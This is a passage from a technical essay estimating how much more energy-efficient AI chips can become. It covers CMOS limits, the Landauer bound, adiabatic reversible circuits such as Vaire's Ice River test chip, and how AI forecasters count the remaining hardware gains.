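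The match suggests that most of the energy at peak goes to arithmetic, although Rubin's newer manufacturing process lets it do arithmetic with somewhat less energy than Exstill's, and a chip may not sustain its rated speed at its rated power. Operators can save a great deal of energy by keeping their chips busy, but to raise peak efficiency, engineers have to reduce the energy that arithmetic uses.

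### A model of the most efficient CMOS chip

How much cheaper could it get? Ho and colleagues answered with a model that has one term for transistors and one for wires:

energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per length × wire length × number of wires × V²)

The estimates are for arithmetic on 4-bit numbers, and each quantity has a range from what the industry already expects to what physics might allow. Each midpoint in the table is the geometric mean of the two ends of the range.

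| Quantity | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 J | 1.7 × 10^-19 J |
| Transistor switches per FLOP | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Wire capacitance per centimetre | 0.2 to 2 picofarads | 0.63 picofarads |
| Length of each wire | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | 49 nanometres |
| Wires charged per FLOP | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | 0.24 volts |

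The number of switches comes from a published design for a 4-bit integer multiplier. It needs about 370 transistors, which Ho and colleagues round down to 300 to allow for optimisation. Typically about 10 percent of transistors switch each cycle, which gives 30 switches. The upper figure assumes that controlling the circuit and making it reliable takes ten times as many transistors, and that all of them switch. The model counts one wire for each switch.

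The estimate of wire length starts from the H100's 700 watts. If all of that power goes into charging wires, and a tenth of the chip's transistors switch in each cycle, each transistor has about 240 nanometres of wire, or five times the spacing between transistors in the densest processes. Keeping that ratio and shrinking the spacing to between 38 and 2.5 nanometres gives the range of wire lengths.

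At the midpoints of the ranges, the transistors use 5.2 × 10^-17 joules per FLOP and the wires 5.5 × 10^-17, which gives about 9 × 10^15 FLOP per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew random combinations from all the ranges and got a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10^15. Their result is lower because in most combinations either the transistor energy or the wire energy is well above its midpoint and makes up most of the total.

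To compare this with the H100, which has no 4-bit mode, they assumed that energy rises with the square of the precision. That makes the limit at 16 bits 16 times lower than at 4 bits, or 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP per joule, which is 207 times (2.3 orders of magnitude) the H100's 1.4 × 10^12. Their summary gives a range of 50 to 1,000 times. This is close to one standard deviation either side of the central estimate, so under their model there is roughly a one-in-three chance that the true limit lies outside the range.

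The model covers only conventional digital chips. It excludes adiabatic circuits, analog computing, optical connections, carbon nanotubes and designs that compute inside the memory.

### What the model leaves out

The only wires in the model are those inside the arithmetic unit, and it omits the energy used to read memory, so its ceiling is much higher than a working computer could reach. At the ceiling, a 4-bit FLOP uses 0.21 femtojoules. Reading one 4-bit number from HBM4 takes about 26 picojoules, enough for 120,000 such FLOPs, and reading one from even a small on-chip memory of the 7-nanometre generation would take enough energy for 2,200. Unless memory improved as well, a chip near the ceiling would use almost all its energy fetching numbers.

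At the optimistic end, the switch count is also too low for AI because it covers only the multiplier. In narrow formats, addition is the larger part of a multiply-add, as Lemieux and Overton also note. Chip designers reduce its share by summing several products before adding them to the running total (Exstill's circuit forms sixteen at a time), but the additions don't shrink with the square of the precision as the multiplications do.

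A third problem affects the energy per switch. Its lower end, 3 × 10^-20 joules, is only about 7 kT. By the e^(-E/kT) rule, thermal noise would spoil about one switch in 1,400, and a FLOP that took 30 switches would go wrong about one time in fifty. (Ho and colleagues also give kT ln 2 as 4 × 10^-21 joules, which is really kT, but they took the range from other estimates and the slip makes no difference to the result.)

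The voltage and the wires matter more than any of these details except memory. The next table starts with the midpoint of each range and replaces the midpoints, one after another, with the pessimistic ends. For the wires, the pessimistic end is roughly what the industry expects by 2037. The last row also sets each transistor's switching energy to its present value of about 30 attojoules. Headroom is relative to Rubin's 4-bit rating, taken as 1.7 × 10^13 FLOP per joule.

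| Assumptions | 4-bit FLOP per joule | Headroom over Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| All midpoints | 9 × 10^15 | 550 |
| Voltage stays at 0.6 | 2.6 × 10^15 | 150 |
| Wire capacitance also stays the same | 9 × 10^14 | 54 |
| Wire length also stays at 190 nanometres | 2.4 × 10^14 | 14 |
| Transistor energy also stays the same | 8 × 10^13 | 4.5 |

With today's transistors and wires, a leaner design that switched only 300 transistors per FLOP would be four or five times more efficient. The rest of the possible improvement requires new devices that work at much lower voltages, and wires that are much shorter and have less capacitance per unit length. Ho and colleagues treat these as possible, which is reasonable for an upper limit, but chipmakers have no plan for achieving them.

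### The headroom from the chips of 2026

Three years of progress have used up some of the 207-fold headroom at 16 bits. At lower precisions, the picture is odder.

| System | Precision | FLOP per joule | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 16 bits | 1.4 × 10^12 | 207 |
| Google Ironwood | 16 bits | 2.3 to 3.9 × 10^12 | 75 to 130 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 16 bits | 1.7 to 2.2 × 10^12 | 130 to 170 |
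| Nvidia Rubin | 8 bits | 7.6 to 9.7 × 10^12 | 120 to 155 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4 bits | 1.5 to 1.9 × 10^13 | 240 to 310 |
| Vera Rubin rack at 227 kilowatts | 4 bits | 1.1 × 10^13 | 420 |

The square rule probably overstates the saving at 4 bits because of the additions, so the true 4-bit ceiling is probably lower than 4.7 × 10^15. Rubin's 4-bit arithmetic falls well short of the 16-fold saving that the rule predicts, so Rubin seems to have more room to improve at 4 bits than the H100 had at 16. Nvidia may still find savings in its 4-bit circuits, which are newer.

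The 16-bit figures are therefore safer, though the H100 comparison still relies on the same rule. These figures imply that CMOS efficiency can still improve about 100-fold, or roughly 20- to 500-fold if the uncertainty is the same as before. A 100-fold improvement is two orders of magnitude, about a third of the gap of 5.5 to 6.7 orders between the best chips of 2026 and a rod-logic accelerator.

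### The 100 kT limit and other estimates

Errors from thermal noise set a separate limit on how little energy a switch can use. AMD's MI455X makes about 2.4 × 10^27 switches in a year if a tenth of its transistors switch in each cycle. Keeping thermal noise to one error a year requires 63 kT per switch. Keeping it to one error a year across a million such chips requires 77 kT.

The energy required changes little with the error rate because it depends on the error rate's logarithm. Kish's range of 70 to 100 kT and Frank's figure of 100 kT are therefore sound for any machine that dissipates its signal energy and has to be reliable. The 100 kT figure leaves a margin for variation between transistors and for other kinds of noise.

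Mamaluy and colleagues use the same 100 kT, or 0.4 attojoules, as the practical floor for reliable logic. Today's transistors alone use 30 to 50 attojoules, about a hundred times the floor. They add that neural networks can tolerate some errors and so could run below the floor. If one faulty switch in a million were acceptable, 14 kT would be enough, about a seventh of the floor. The circuits that handle instructions and addresses would still need to be reliable.

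The hundredfold gain is hard to achieve because even short wires have too much capacitance. At 0.6 volts, a node that uses 100 kT can have a capacitance of only 1.15 attofarads, about that of 6 nanometres of ordinary wire. At 0.1 volts, it could have about 200 nanometres of wire, but that would leave no capacitance for the transistor. As long as the supply stays above half a volt, no circuit with real wires can reach the energy floor for reliable switching, and the wires and the voltage set the limit instead.

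This helps explain why Frank and Edwards, working from the industry roadmap, expect the energy used by a gate and its wires to fall only by half between 2022 and 2037. Their forecast is compatible with the hundredfold headroom because the roadmap describes what chipmakers expect to manufacture at useful speeds.

Some recent estimates put the limit of CMOS efficiency much closer. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the energy floor as about 100 femtojoules per operation, citing Ho and colleagues among others. But Ho and colleagues' central estimate is about 3.4 femtojoules at 16 bits and 0.2 at 4 bits. The 100-femtojoule figure is closer to the roughly 150 femtojoules they list as the present energy of the logic in a 16-bit FLOP. Rubin's rating works out to 51 to 66 femtojoules per 4-bit FLOP, so chips are already below the supposed floor at that precision.

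Mamaluy and colleagues have a better reason for pessimism, which is that a digital multiply-add involves thousands of switching events and uses 0.1 to 5 picojoules in logic alone. A better switch therefore cannot by itself bring an operation into the range they think AI will need, 1 to 100 femtojoules. They favour analog circuits that replace those thousands of events with a few transfers of charge. Their starting point of 10 to 100 picojoules per operation for a complete system is far above the rated energy use of 2026 accelerators, but it fits lightly loaded chips. The B300 in Exstill's test used 48 picojoules per FLOP with sixteen users and 138 with one.

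They also report a US Department of Energy target to make microelectronics 100 times more efficient in ten years and 1,000 times in twenty. A hundredfold gain in a decade means doubling efficiency every 1.5 years. Efficiency last improved that fast before 2000, when the voltage was still falling. The target may be achievable for whole systems, which can still save a lot of energy on data movement and idle time. For peak arithmetic, meeting it would by the mid-2030s use up nearly all the improvement that the Ho model allows.

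### Do wires have a floor of their own?

Since wires account for so much of the energy, the limit for CMOS depends on how far their losses can fall. One view is that they can't fall much further. On this view, a wire is like a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and each tile holds a bit and copies it to the next. Every copy has to stand out from thermal noise, so a signal would need roughly kT of energy for each nanometre it travels.

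Real wires are not far above that floor. By the figures used earlier, an on-chip wire at 0.7 volts uses about 6 kT per bit per nanometre. The thinnest nerve fibres use about 24 kT, and those with an insulating sheath use a little over 1 kT. Supporters of the floor think evolution and engineering arrived at similar figures with completely different materials, which suggests to them that both ran into the same trade-off between energy and size.

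Opponents reply that metal wires don't work like rows of tiles. The electrons that carry current in a metal spread over many atoms and don't pass a bit from one atom to the next. A signal also crosses a wire a tenth of a millimetre long in much less time than the voltage takes to rise, so the whole wire changes voltage almost together and never holds different bits at its two ends. No energy is therefore spent on copying the bit along the wire.

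One explanation for the energy lost in chips is a mismatch in voltage between wires and transistors. The electrical engineer Eli Yablonovitch has pointed out that a wire needs less than a millivolt to carry a signal clearly above its own thermal noise, whereas an ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch. Chips use the transistor's voltage for both. Because energy is proportional to the square of voltage, a wire at 0.7 millivolts would use about 500,000 times less energy than one at 500 millivolts.

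This second account is better physics because it uses the standard theory of electrical noise, which describes on-chip wires well. The tile model seems to come from a misreading. Ralph Cavin, Victor Zhirnov and others introduced the tiles in papers about the densest processor imaginable, in which wires are as small as the switches. The energy in their calculation comes mainly from delivering each switch's output to several others, not from the distance the signal travels. A defender of the floor has since narrowed the claim to a trade-off for very small devices that dissipate all their signal energy, and accepts that light or larger signals can do better over long distances.

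To use the lower voltage, engineers would need a switch that responds to it, or a tiny transformer at the input of every transistor. A mechanical relay can respond to a small voltage because its moving part carries many electrons' worth of charge, and the 50-millivolt relays already built would cut wire losses about 200-fold compared with a 0.7-volt supply. Other candidates include transistors that work by quantum tunnelling and stacks of piezoelectric material that step the voltage up. None of these has reached mass production, and both sides of the dispute doubt that this approach will soon make commercial chips orders of magnitude more efficient.

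The dispute affects the Ho model, in which charging a wire takes about 0.9 kT per nanometre at the midpoints and about 0.05 kT per nanometre in the most optimistic case. If the floor of roughly kT per nanometre were real, the optimistic half of the model's range for wires would be ruled out. Without the floor, that half remains physically possible, but it depends on a supply voltage of 0.1 to 0.24 volts, which is too low for the fast transistors in today's accelerators.

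## The cost of erasing bits and circuits that avoid it

A switch that worked at a lower voltage would overcome the limits of CMOS, but the Landauer bound would still apply to every bit the machine erased. The minimum energy per FLOP on such a machine is the number of bits the FLOP erases multiplied by the bound. Circuits that avoid erasing bits can use less energy than this, and engineers have begun to build them in silicon.

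### How many bits a FLOP erases

A 16-bit multiply-add with a 32-bit running total takes 2,400 to 3,300 simple gates and counts as two FLOPs, so each FLOP takes 1,200 to 1,650 gates. A conventional circuit overwrites every gate's output when the next inputs arrive. Freitas estimates that this erases 0.1 to 1 bits per gate per cycle. The upper figure is about right for a busy gate, since a NAND gate with random inputs outputs 1 three times out of four, and its output therefore holds 0.81 bits of information.

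Real accelerators have many more gates than the arithmetic needs. The H100 has the equivalent of 37,000 gates for each 16-bit FLOP it performs per cycle, though some of them serve other number formats. The table gives the floor for each case and the headroom relative to Rubin's 2 × 10^12 FLOP per joule at 16 bits.

| What the machine erases | Bits per FLOP | Minimum joules per FLOP | FLOP per joule | Headroom over Rubin |
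|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the inputs and the old total | 32 | 9 × 10^-20 | 1.1 × 10^19 | 5 million |
| 0.1 bits per gate, smallest multiply-add | 120 | 3.4 × 10^-19 | 2.9 × 10^18 | 1.5 million |
| 1 bit per gate, multiply-add made of NAND gates | 1,650 | 4.7 × 10^-18 | 2.1 × 10^17 | 110,000 |
| 0.1 bits per gate, with the H100's overhead | 3,700 | 1.1 × 10^-17 | 9.4 × 10^16 | 47,000 |
| 1 bit per gate, with the H100's overhead | 37,000 | 1.1 × 10^-16 | 9.4 × 10^15 | 4,700 |

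For conventional logic, the Landauer floor is 3.7 to 6.2 orders of magnitude below the energy Rubin uses, with the middle of the range near five. Ordinary CMOS can probably improve by only about two orders of magnitude.

The first row is much lower because 64 bits of input determine all the gates' outputs, so together the outputs can't hold more than 64 bits of information. A conventional circuit resets each gate separately and releases heat for the same information many times over. A multiply-add need not lose even 64 bits. If the machine keeps the two numbers it multiplied, it can recover the old total by subtracting their product from the new total, apart from whatever rounding discarded.

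### How much of the rods' advantage is the Landauer bound

If Drexler's benchmark processor erases every register in each cycle, erasure takes about half of its power, so the design already uses only about twice the power that this erasure requires.

The Landauer bound also divides the benchmark's advantage over silicon into two parts. Averaged over the whole chip, AMD's MI455X uses about 10^-17 joules per gate per cycle, and the benchmark uses 6 × 10^-23, which is 5.2 orders of magnitude less. A machine that erased one bit per gate per cycle at the bound would use 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. That is 3.5 orders of magnitude less than the MI455X, and the benchmark gains the other 1.7 by erasing fewer bits. If conventional logic erases only 0.1 bits per gate per cycle, the first part is 4.5 orders of magnitude and the second is 0.7.

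Between two-thirds and seven-eighths of the projected advantage therefore comes from the gap between CMOS and the Landauer bound. Neither this share nor the rest depends on moving parts. Any technology that wasted little energy beyond the bound and erased few bits would have the same advantage.

### Fast erasure and reliable erasure

Reaching the bound takes infinitely long. Konopik, Korten and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental energy cost of finite-time computing*, write the energy needed to erase a bit in a time τ as

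energy = kT ln 2 + a/τ

where a is a constant that depends on the device. The second term is a kind of friction, and it doubles when the machine works twice as fast. The formula holds for processes slow enough to stay close to equilibrium, and experiments on several kinds of bit have found the same 1/τ behaviour.

The losses in a reversible gate often follow the same rule without the kT ln 2 term, so one constant allows a rough comparison of very different devices. The DNA and transistor figures below come from Frank, and the rod-logic figure assumes that a gate loses 1.3 × 10^-23 joules in 0.1 nanoseconds.

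| Process | a, in joule-seconds | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One bit operation on an Intel Xeon Phi processor | 10^-20 | Measured power |
| Adding one unit to a strand of DNA | 1.6 × 10^-22 | Estimate from biology |
| Adiabatic switching of a 1998 transistor | 1.2 × 10^-22 | Estimate |
| Erasing a molecular magnet at about 1 kelvin | 1.1 × 10^-29 | Experiment |
| Rod-logic gate | 1.3 × 10^-33 | Projection |
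| Planck's constant | 6.6 × 10^-34 | Suggested quantum limit |
| Link lock, joint friction only | About 10^-34 | Projection from simulation |

The molecular magnet has the lowest value that Konopik and colleagues found in any experiment. At a billion erasures per second, its friction term would be 1.1 × 10^-20 joules, almost four times the Landauer bound at room temperature, before counting any energy for cooling. The rod-logic gate would have to be nearly 10,000 times better. The link lock's value is below Planck's constant, which Konopik and colleagues suggest is the lowest possible. Their argument isn't a proof and concerns erasure, so it doesn't rule out the lock, but it is a reason to doubt that joint friction would be the lock's main loss.

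The Xeon Phi's value is less meaningful. Konopik and colleagues extrapolate it to one operation per second and get only a few times the Landauer bound. But a CMOS gate loses ½CV² per switch however slowly it runs, unless the designer also lowers the voltage, so a real chip would use far more energy than that.

Conventional logic needs signals of roughly 60 to 100 kT to work reliably, and it turns the whole signal into heat. A machine that recovered its signal energy could in principle erase bits very reliably for only about kT ln 2 each. If a tenth of the 1,650 gates in a FLOP switch at 100 kT each, the FLOP takes 7 × 10^-17 joules, and Rubin uses about 7,000 times as much. This estimate is a better guide than the Landauer bound to what irreversible logic could achieve with ideal switches and no wires.

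Cooling makes some devices look closer to the bound than they are. Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, describes a superconducting memory bit that uses an estimated five times the bound to flip at −269 °C. If that bound is for the bit's own temperature, each flip uses about 2 × 10^-22 joules. With the energy for refrigeration included, the total would be five times the room-temperature bound if the refrigerator were perfect. If the refrigerator used 500 joules to remove each joule of heat, the total would be about 10^-19 joules, or 35 times the room-temperature bound.

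Faster operations lose more energy, so many slow processors can use less energy than one fast one. Konopik and colleagues compare a serial machine, which must run faster to finish a larger problem by the same deadline, with a parallel machine, which adds processors instead. The serial machine's friction loss per operation grows in proportion to the size of the problem, while the parallel machine's stays constant. By their formula, if just one percent of a trillion operations must run in sequence, the friction loss per operation is 100 million times that of the fully parallel machine, though still 10,000 times less than that of the serial one. Their ideal parallel machine also has a processor for every operation, which no real computer could have.

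### Charging a wire gradually

CMOS loses ½CV² when it charges a wire because it connects the uncharged wire directly to the full supply voltage. If the circuit instead connects the wire to half the voltage first and then to the full voltage, each step covers only V/2 and loses ½C(V/2)², so the two together lose ¼CV², half as much. With N equal steps, the loss falls to ½CV²/N.

Adiabatic switching replaces the steps with a smooth ramp. If the supply rises from 0 to V over a time t, much longer than RC, the current is steady at CV/t. The voltage across the transistor's resistance R is then only V × RC/t, and

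energy lost = charge × voltage drop = CV × (V × RC/t) = (RC/t) × CV²

Charging a gate by ramping the supply voltage up over a time t loses 2RC/t times as much energy as charging it abruptly. For a gate with an RC of 10 picoseconds, a ramp of 100 picoseconds loses 20 percent as much energy as abrupt charging, and a ramp of a nanosecond loses 2 percent. Ramping the supply back down returns most of the stored energy.

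The saving depends on two rules, which Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial (2026) set out in *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock*. A circuit must never turn a transistor on while there is a voltage across it, or turn one off while current flows through it. Breaking either rule causes a loss proportional to CV² that a slower ramp doesn't reduce.

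These rules are the reason an adiabatic circuit has to be logically reversible. To discharge a wire gradually, the circuit must connect it to a supply that starts at the wire's own voltage, so the connection must depend on whether the wire holds a 0 or a 1. If the circuit has already overwritten the inputs that determined that value, it may connect the wire to the wrong voltage and lose the signal energy. *RENESIS* points out that erasing a bit in such a circuit dissipates far more than kT ln 2. For a typical gate and its wires in 2022, the loss would be roughly 490 attojoules, 170,000 times as much. Avoiding erasure in silicon therefore saves energy even when dissipation is still far above the Landauer bound.

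### The price in hardware

Bennett's method clears intermediate results by running the steps backwards. This is called uncomputing, and it roughly doubles the number of gate operations. A long program can't keep every intermediate result, so it has to uncompute in blocks and repeat some of the work later, which takes more time but less memory. *RENESIS* starts with an ordinary circuit design and checks whether a reversible version would recover enough energy to justify the spare wires, leftover outputs and uncomputing it needs.

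Adiabatic gates are also larger. In a family of them that Łukowski and colleagues simulated in a commercial 16-nanometre process, an inverter takes six transistors instead of the usual two, and a NAND gate takes eight instead of four, because every gate also produces the opposite of its output. The power supply also serves as the clock. Its voltage rises while a gate computes, holds steady while the next gate reads the result, falls to recover the energy, and then stays low until the next cycle. Four such supplies, each a quarter of a cycle apart, drive successive gates.

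Signals that arrive early have to wait for the right quarter-cycle, and holding them takes extra gates. In a circuit that compares two 4-bit numbers, 11 of the 22 gates only delay a signal. Each adiabatic gate also charges a wire in every cycle, even if its output hasn't changed. In ordinary CMOS, only about a tenth of the transistors typically switch in a given cycle, so most gates use little energy. An adiabatic gate must therefore recover about 90 percent of its energy to match an ordinary gate with the same capacitance and voltage.

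The gates in this simulation are only partly reversible. The transistor that returns the charge stops conducting when the supply falls below its threshold voltage, so the remaining charge is wasted. Other charge flows onto the wrong output before the gate settles, or gets trapped between transistors in the more complex gates. Łukowski and colleagues found that the gates used up to about five times less energy than ordinary CMOS at reduced speeds and higher voltages.

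### Slowing the clock tenfold

Suppose a reversible chip loses 100 units of energy per operation at full speed, 99 in charging wires and 1 through leakage. Slowing the clock tenfold makes each voltage ramp take ten times as long, which cuts the charging loss to 9.9 units. But the transistors also leak for ten times as long, so leakage rises to 10 units. The total loss falls to 19.9 units, about a fifth of the original.

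The chip now does a tenth as much work per second, so matching the original output takes ten chips, which together draw a fifth of the original power. Slowing the clock tenfold again would cut the charging loss to 1 unit but raise leakage to 100, which would eliminate the saving. The total loss is lowest at the speed where the two losses are equal.

Without leakage, ten chips running at a tenth of the speed would together draw a tenth of the power of one chip at full speed. FirstPrinciples gives a similar example from Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the London start-up Vaire Computing, in which halving the clock speed and doubling the number of chips halves the power use. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes AI as the most promising use for such chips because so much of its work can run in parallel. It adds that slow, cool chips could sit closer together, which would shorten the wires between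 them.

The extra chips would cost far more than the electricity they save. An accelerator that draws 2.3 kilowatts uses about 100,000 kilowatt-hours in five years, which costs roughly $8,000 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Such chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars each, and saving most of that $8,000 would require buying nine more. Slow reversible chips make economic sense only if silicon becomes much cheaper, or if power and cooling are so scarce that operators can't buy more.

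### What adiabatic CMOS could gain

In 2023, Frank and Edwards calculated the best case for transistors from the industry's 2022 to 2037 roadmap, assuming a typical load of wires on each gate. For a range of power limits, they looked for the voltage, speed and gate density that would give the most switching per square centimetre.

| Kind of switching | Energy per switch, in attojoules | Improvement on 2022 |
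|---|---|---|
| Conventional, 2022 | 490 | – |
| Conventional, 2037 | 240 | 2 |
| Conventional, at the most efficient voltage | 9.8 | 50 |
| Adiabatic, standard voltage | 0.76 | 640 |
| Adiabatic, at the most efficient voltage | 0.099 | 5,000 |

The best adiabatic case runs at 0.245 volts. It uses about 400 times less energy than conventional switching at the same voltage, and about 100 times less than at the voltage where conventional switching is most efficient. It still uses 0.099 attojoules, or 24 kT, which is 34 times the Landauer bound, because leakage prevents the circuit from saving more energy by running more slowly.

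These figures are for chips that draw only 10 milliwatts each, so the gates switch slowly. The estimates are also preliminary and leave out the extra gates that reversible logic needs and leakage through the insulation of the transistor's control terminal. Frank and Edwards warn that the energy in each transistor's channel, about 27 kT, may be too low to withstand thermal noise.

If a multiply-add took twice its usual 3,300 gates at 0.099 attojoules each, it would use 6.5 × 10^-16 joules, or 3 × 10^15 16-bit FLOP per joule. That is about 1,500 times Rubin's efficiency and ten times the central estimate by Ho and colleagues for conventional CMOS. This figure covers only arithmetic, and a chip that read its numbers from today's memory would lose nearly all the gain.

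### Chips that recover some of their energy

About a dozen research programmes have made adiabatic CMOS test chips, according to DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*. Many worked as expected, but none became commercially useful. DeBenedictis blames the power supply. A reversible chip needs almost as much current as an ordinary one, and it saves energy by using a resonant circuit to recover energy and reuse it in the next cycle, but the coils in that circuit also lose energy. With a Q factor of 20, which is plausible for a coil on a chip, the resonator loses about 30 percent of its stored energy in every cycle. Frank and Edwards report a Q of about 3,000 for a resonator design, which means a loss of 0.2 percent per cycle, but that was in a simulation with a simple load.

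DeBenedictis proposes superconducting coils, which store energy in the motion of the charge carriers and take up less space. One layer of coils could supply a small chip that controls a quantum computer and already runs at 4 kelvin. Nvidia's B200, an AI accelerator from the generation before Rubin, would need hundreds of layers.

Vaire's test chip, Ice River, combines reversible logic with a resonant power supply on one chip. Frank, who now works at Vaire, says no earlier chip had both. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that in an August 2025 test, the chip used around 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation.

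Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports that Ice River uses a 22-nanometre process and handles data at 500 megahertz. Its energy recovery factor was 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder. Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* defines this factor as the energy in the logic signals divided by the energy lost per cycle. The capacitors therefore recovered 44 percent of the signal energy (1 − 1/1.77), and the adder recovered 29 percent.

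Both results fell short of expectations. Clarke, in *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy*, reported that simulations had predicted 50 percent energy recycling before the chip arrived. Kahn (2025) reported Vaire's claim that its technology could halve the electricity needed for many computations.

The comparison may also overstate the adder's advantage. Quantum Zeitgeist describes the baseline as a standard square-wave driver, which suggests that Vaire compared two ways of powering a circuit and did not test its adder against the best ordinary adder. Earley told Clarke that the logic on the first chip was simple and unoptimised, and that the second would aim for competitive speed, power and area. In April 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's silicon as a proof of concept. FirstPrinciples reports that Vaire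 plans a commercial chip for 2027 or 2028 and puts the theoretical gain at 4,000-fold.

### Could silicon take over the molecular machines' gains?

In theory, adiabatic switching in silicon could close about half of the energy gap between today's chips and the rod-logic benchmark, measured in orders of magnitude. Today's gates use 6.9 orders of magnitude more energy per switch than the benchmark uses per gate per cycle. Frank and Edwards' best adiabatic gate would use 3.2 orders more than the benchmark, closing 3.7 of the 6.9. If only a tenth of today's gates switch in each cycle, the present gap is 5.9 orders, and adiabatic switching would close 2.7 of them. Doubling the number of gates for uncomputing would reduce the improvement by 0.3 orders in either case.

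The result depends heavily on how much energy the rods would lose. If critics are right that friction is 1,000 times higher than Drexler calculated, a rod-logic gate would lose about 1.3 × 10^-20 joules per cycle. The best adiabatic gate's loss would then be within a factor of eight of that, and molecular rods would have only a small energy advantage, though they would still be far smaller.

Engineers have so far demonstrated very little of this energy saving. To use 400 times less energy than conventional switching at the same voltage, a circuit would have to recover 99.75 percent of its signal energy. Ice River's adder recovered 29 percent, which means it used about 1.4 times less energy.

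## How AI forecasters count the hardware gain that remains

Forecasts of AI progress often include a figure for how much better computer hardware can still get. Published figures range from less than one order of magnitude to more than six. They aren't directly comparable, because some forecasters measure gains in energy, some in price and some in speed, and they start from chips of different years and assume different limits. Most of the disagreement that remains after correcting for these differences is about whether anyone will replace CMOS.

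### Counts of energy

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, measures the remaining hardware gain by energy efficiency. Its 2025 paper *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that efficiency could improve by about two orders of magnitude within the present paradigm and by about six if chips approach the Landauer bound. Reversible computing might add more.

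The lower figure is the 200-fold CMOS estimate by Ho and colleagues, so it isn't separate evidence. Forethought calculated the higher one itself. The Landauer bound allows about 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule, and Forethought assumes that a FLOP on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits. Eight are erased because two 8-bit numbers go in and one comes out, and the rest allow for intermediate steps. That gives 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, about 6.5 orders of magnitude above the 10^13 that Forethought takes as current. Rubin's 8-bit rating is close to 10^13, so the gap is still about that size in 2026.

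A conventional 8-bit multiplier would erase far more than ten bits, however. It has roughly 590 gates, which would erase 59 to 590 bits at Freitas's rate of 0.1 to 1 bits per gate. That would leave a gain of 4.7 to 5.7 orders of magnitude. Forethought presents its figure as a limit for non-reversible computing, but a chip could reach that figure only by computing reversibly inside each multiplier.

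Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* gives a much lower estimate of the remaining gain. Cannell estimated that a 2021 GPU moved a few hundred electrons for each transistor that switched. The smallest conceivable transistor would move one, which put GPUs about two orders of magnitude from the limit. If each transistor also needs about ten short stretches of wire, each with its own minimum energy, the gap is closer to one order of magnitude. Cannell expected real chips to improve by less than one order of magnitude.

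That forecast has held so far. Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip of 2021, performed about 7.8 × 10^11 16-bit FLOP per joule, and Rubin performs two to three times as many. AI chips have gained more than this by moving to 4-bit arithmetic, but energy per switch doesn't measure that gain.

In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil objected that physics doesn't require a machine to dissipate its signal energy or to lose energy when it moves a bit. Cannell put the minimum for an 8-bit analog multiplication at about 6,000 electron-volts, while DaemonicSigil put the digital minimum below 0.32 electron-volts. Cannell replied that his essay covered only conventional, irreversible computers. The two minimums differ by 4.3 orders of magnitude, almost exactly as much as Forethought's two figures do, so both disputes are largely about which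 kind of machine to consider.

Cannell's estimate for arithmetic is also less pessimistic than it sounds. Rubin uses more than 200 times Cannell's 6,000 electron-volts for an 8-bit multiply-add, which leaves about 2.3 orders of magnitude of possible improvement, close to what Ho and colleagues found. Cannell's overall count is so low because of the supposed minimum for wires, which is the weakest part of the argument. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* describes a 2023 contest to check the essay's claims. One entrant calculated that a 100-metre coaxial cable could lose about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of Cannell's minimum. The organiser, who had given a talk on Cannell's views, became much more sceptical of them.

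### Counts of price and speed

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines estimated when someone could afford to train an AI system that would transform the economy, so it forecast hardware progress in FLOP per dollar. According to Lennart Heim's summary in *Transformative AI and Compute*, Cotra assumed that FLOP per dollar would double every 2.5 years and level off by 2100, six orders of magnitude above its 2020 level. It had risen by twelve orders of magnitude in the previous 60 years. Cotra called this forecast probably the least informed part of the model.

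Heim also summarises how the price could fall 144-fold in the first 20 years or so. Better transistors contribute a factor of 3, and chips designed for deep learning, including their use of lower precision, contribute a factor of 6. The remaining factor of 8 is economic. If progress slows, chipmakers can spread their research costs over more chips, buyers can spread the purchase price over more years, and larger, more specialised production lowers costs further. This economic factor makes up about 40 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale and needs no improvement in efficiency.

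Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Cotra's forecast underestimated the growth of effective compute, which includes better algorithms as well as hardware. That error in the wider forecast is only weak evidence about where hardware prices will level off.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from an H100 that costs $40,000 and performs about 10^18 FLOP per year per dollar. It sets the maximum at 10^23, five orders of magnitude higher. It calculates this maximum from Ho and colleagues' ceiling for 4-bit arithmetic, assuming that electricity costs one cent per kilowatt-hour (3.6 × 10^8 joules per dollar) and spreading the cost over ten years.

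More efficient CMOS at the same precision accounts for only 2.3 of those five orders of magnitude. Reducing precision from 16 bits to 4 adds another 1.2, and the last 1.5 require cheap electricity and hardware that costs far less than today's. *GATE* acknowledges that minimising energy use and energy cost separately may not give the lowest price.

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* forecasts the speed of a single GPU. The research group, which also published the CMOS model by Ho and colleagues, fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. The model has two variables, transistor size and number of cores, and assumes a minimum transistor size of about 0.7 nanometres. It predicts that GPU speed will plateau between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOPs per second on 32-bit numbers.

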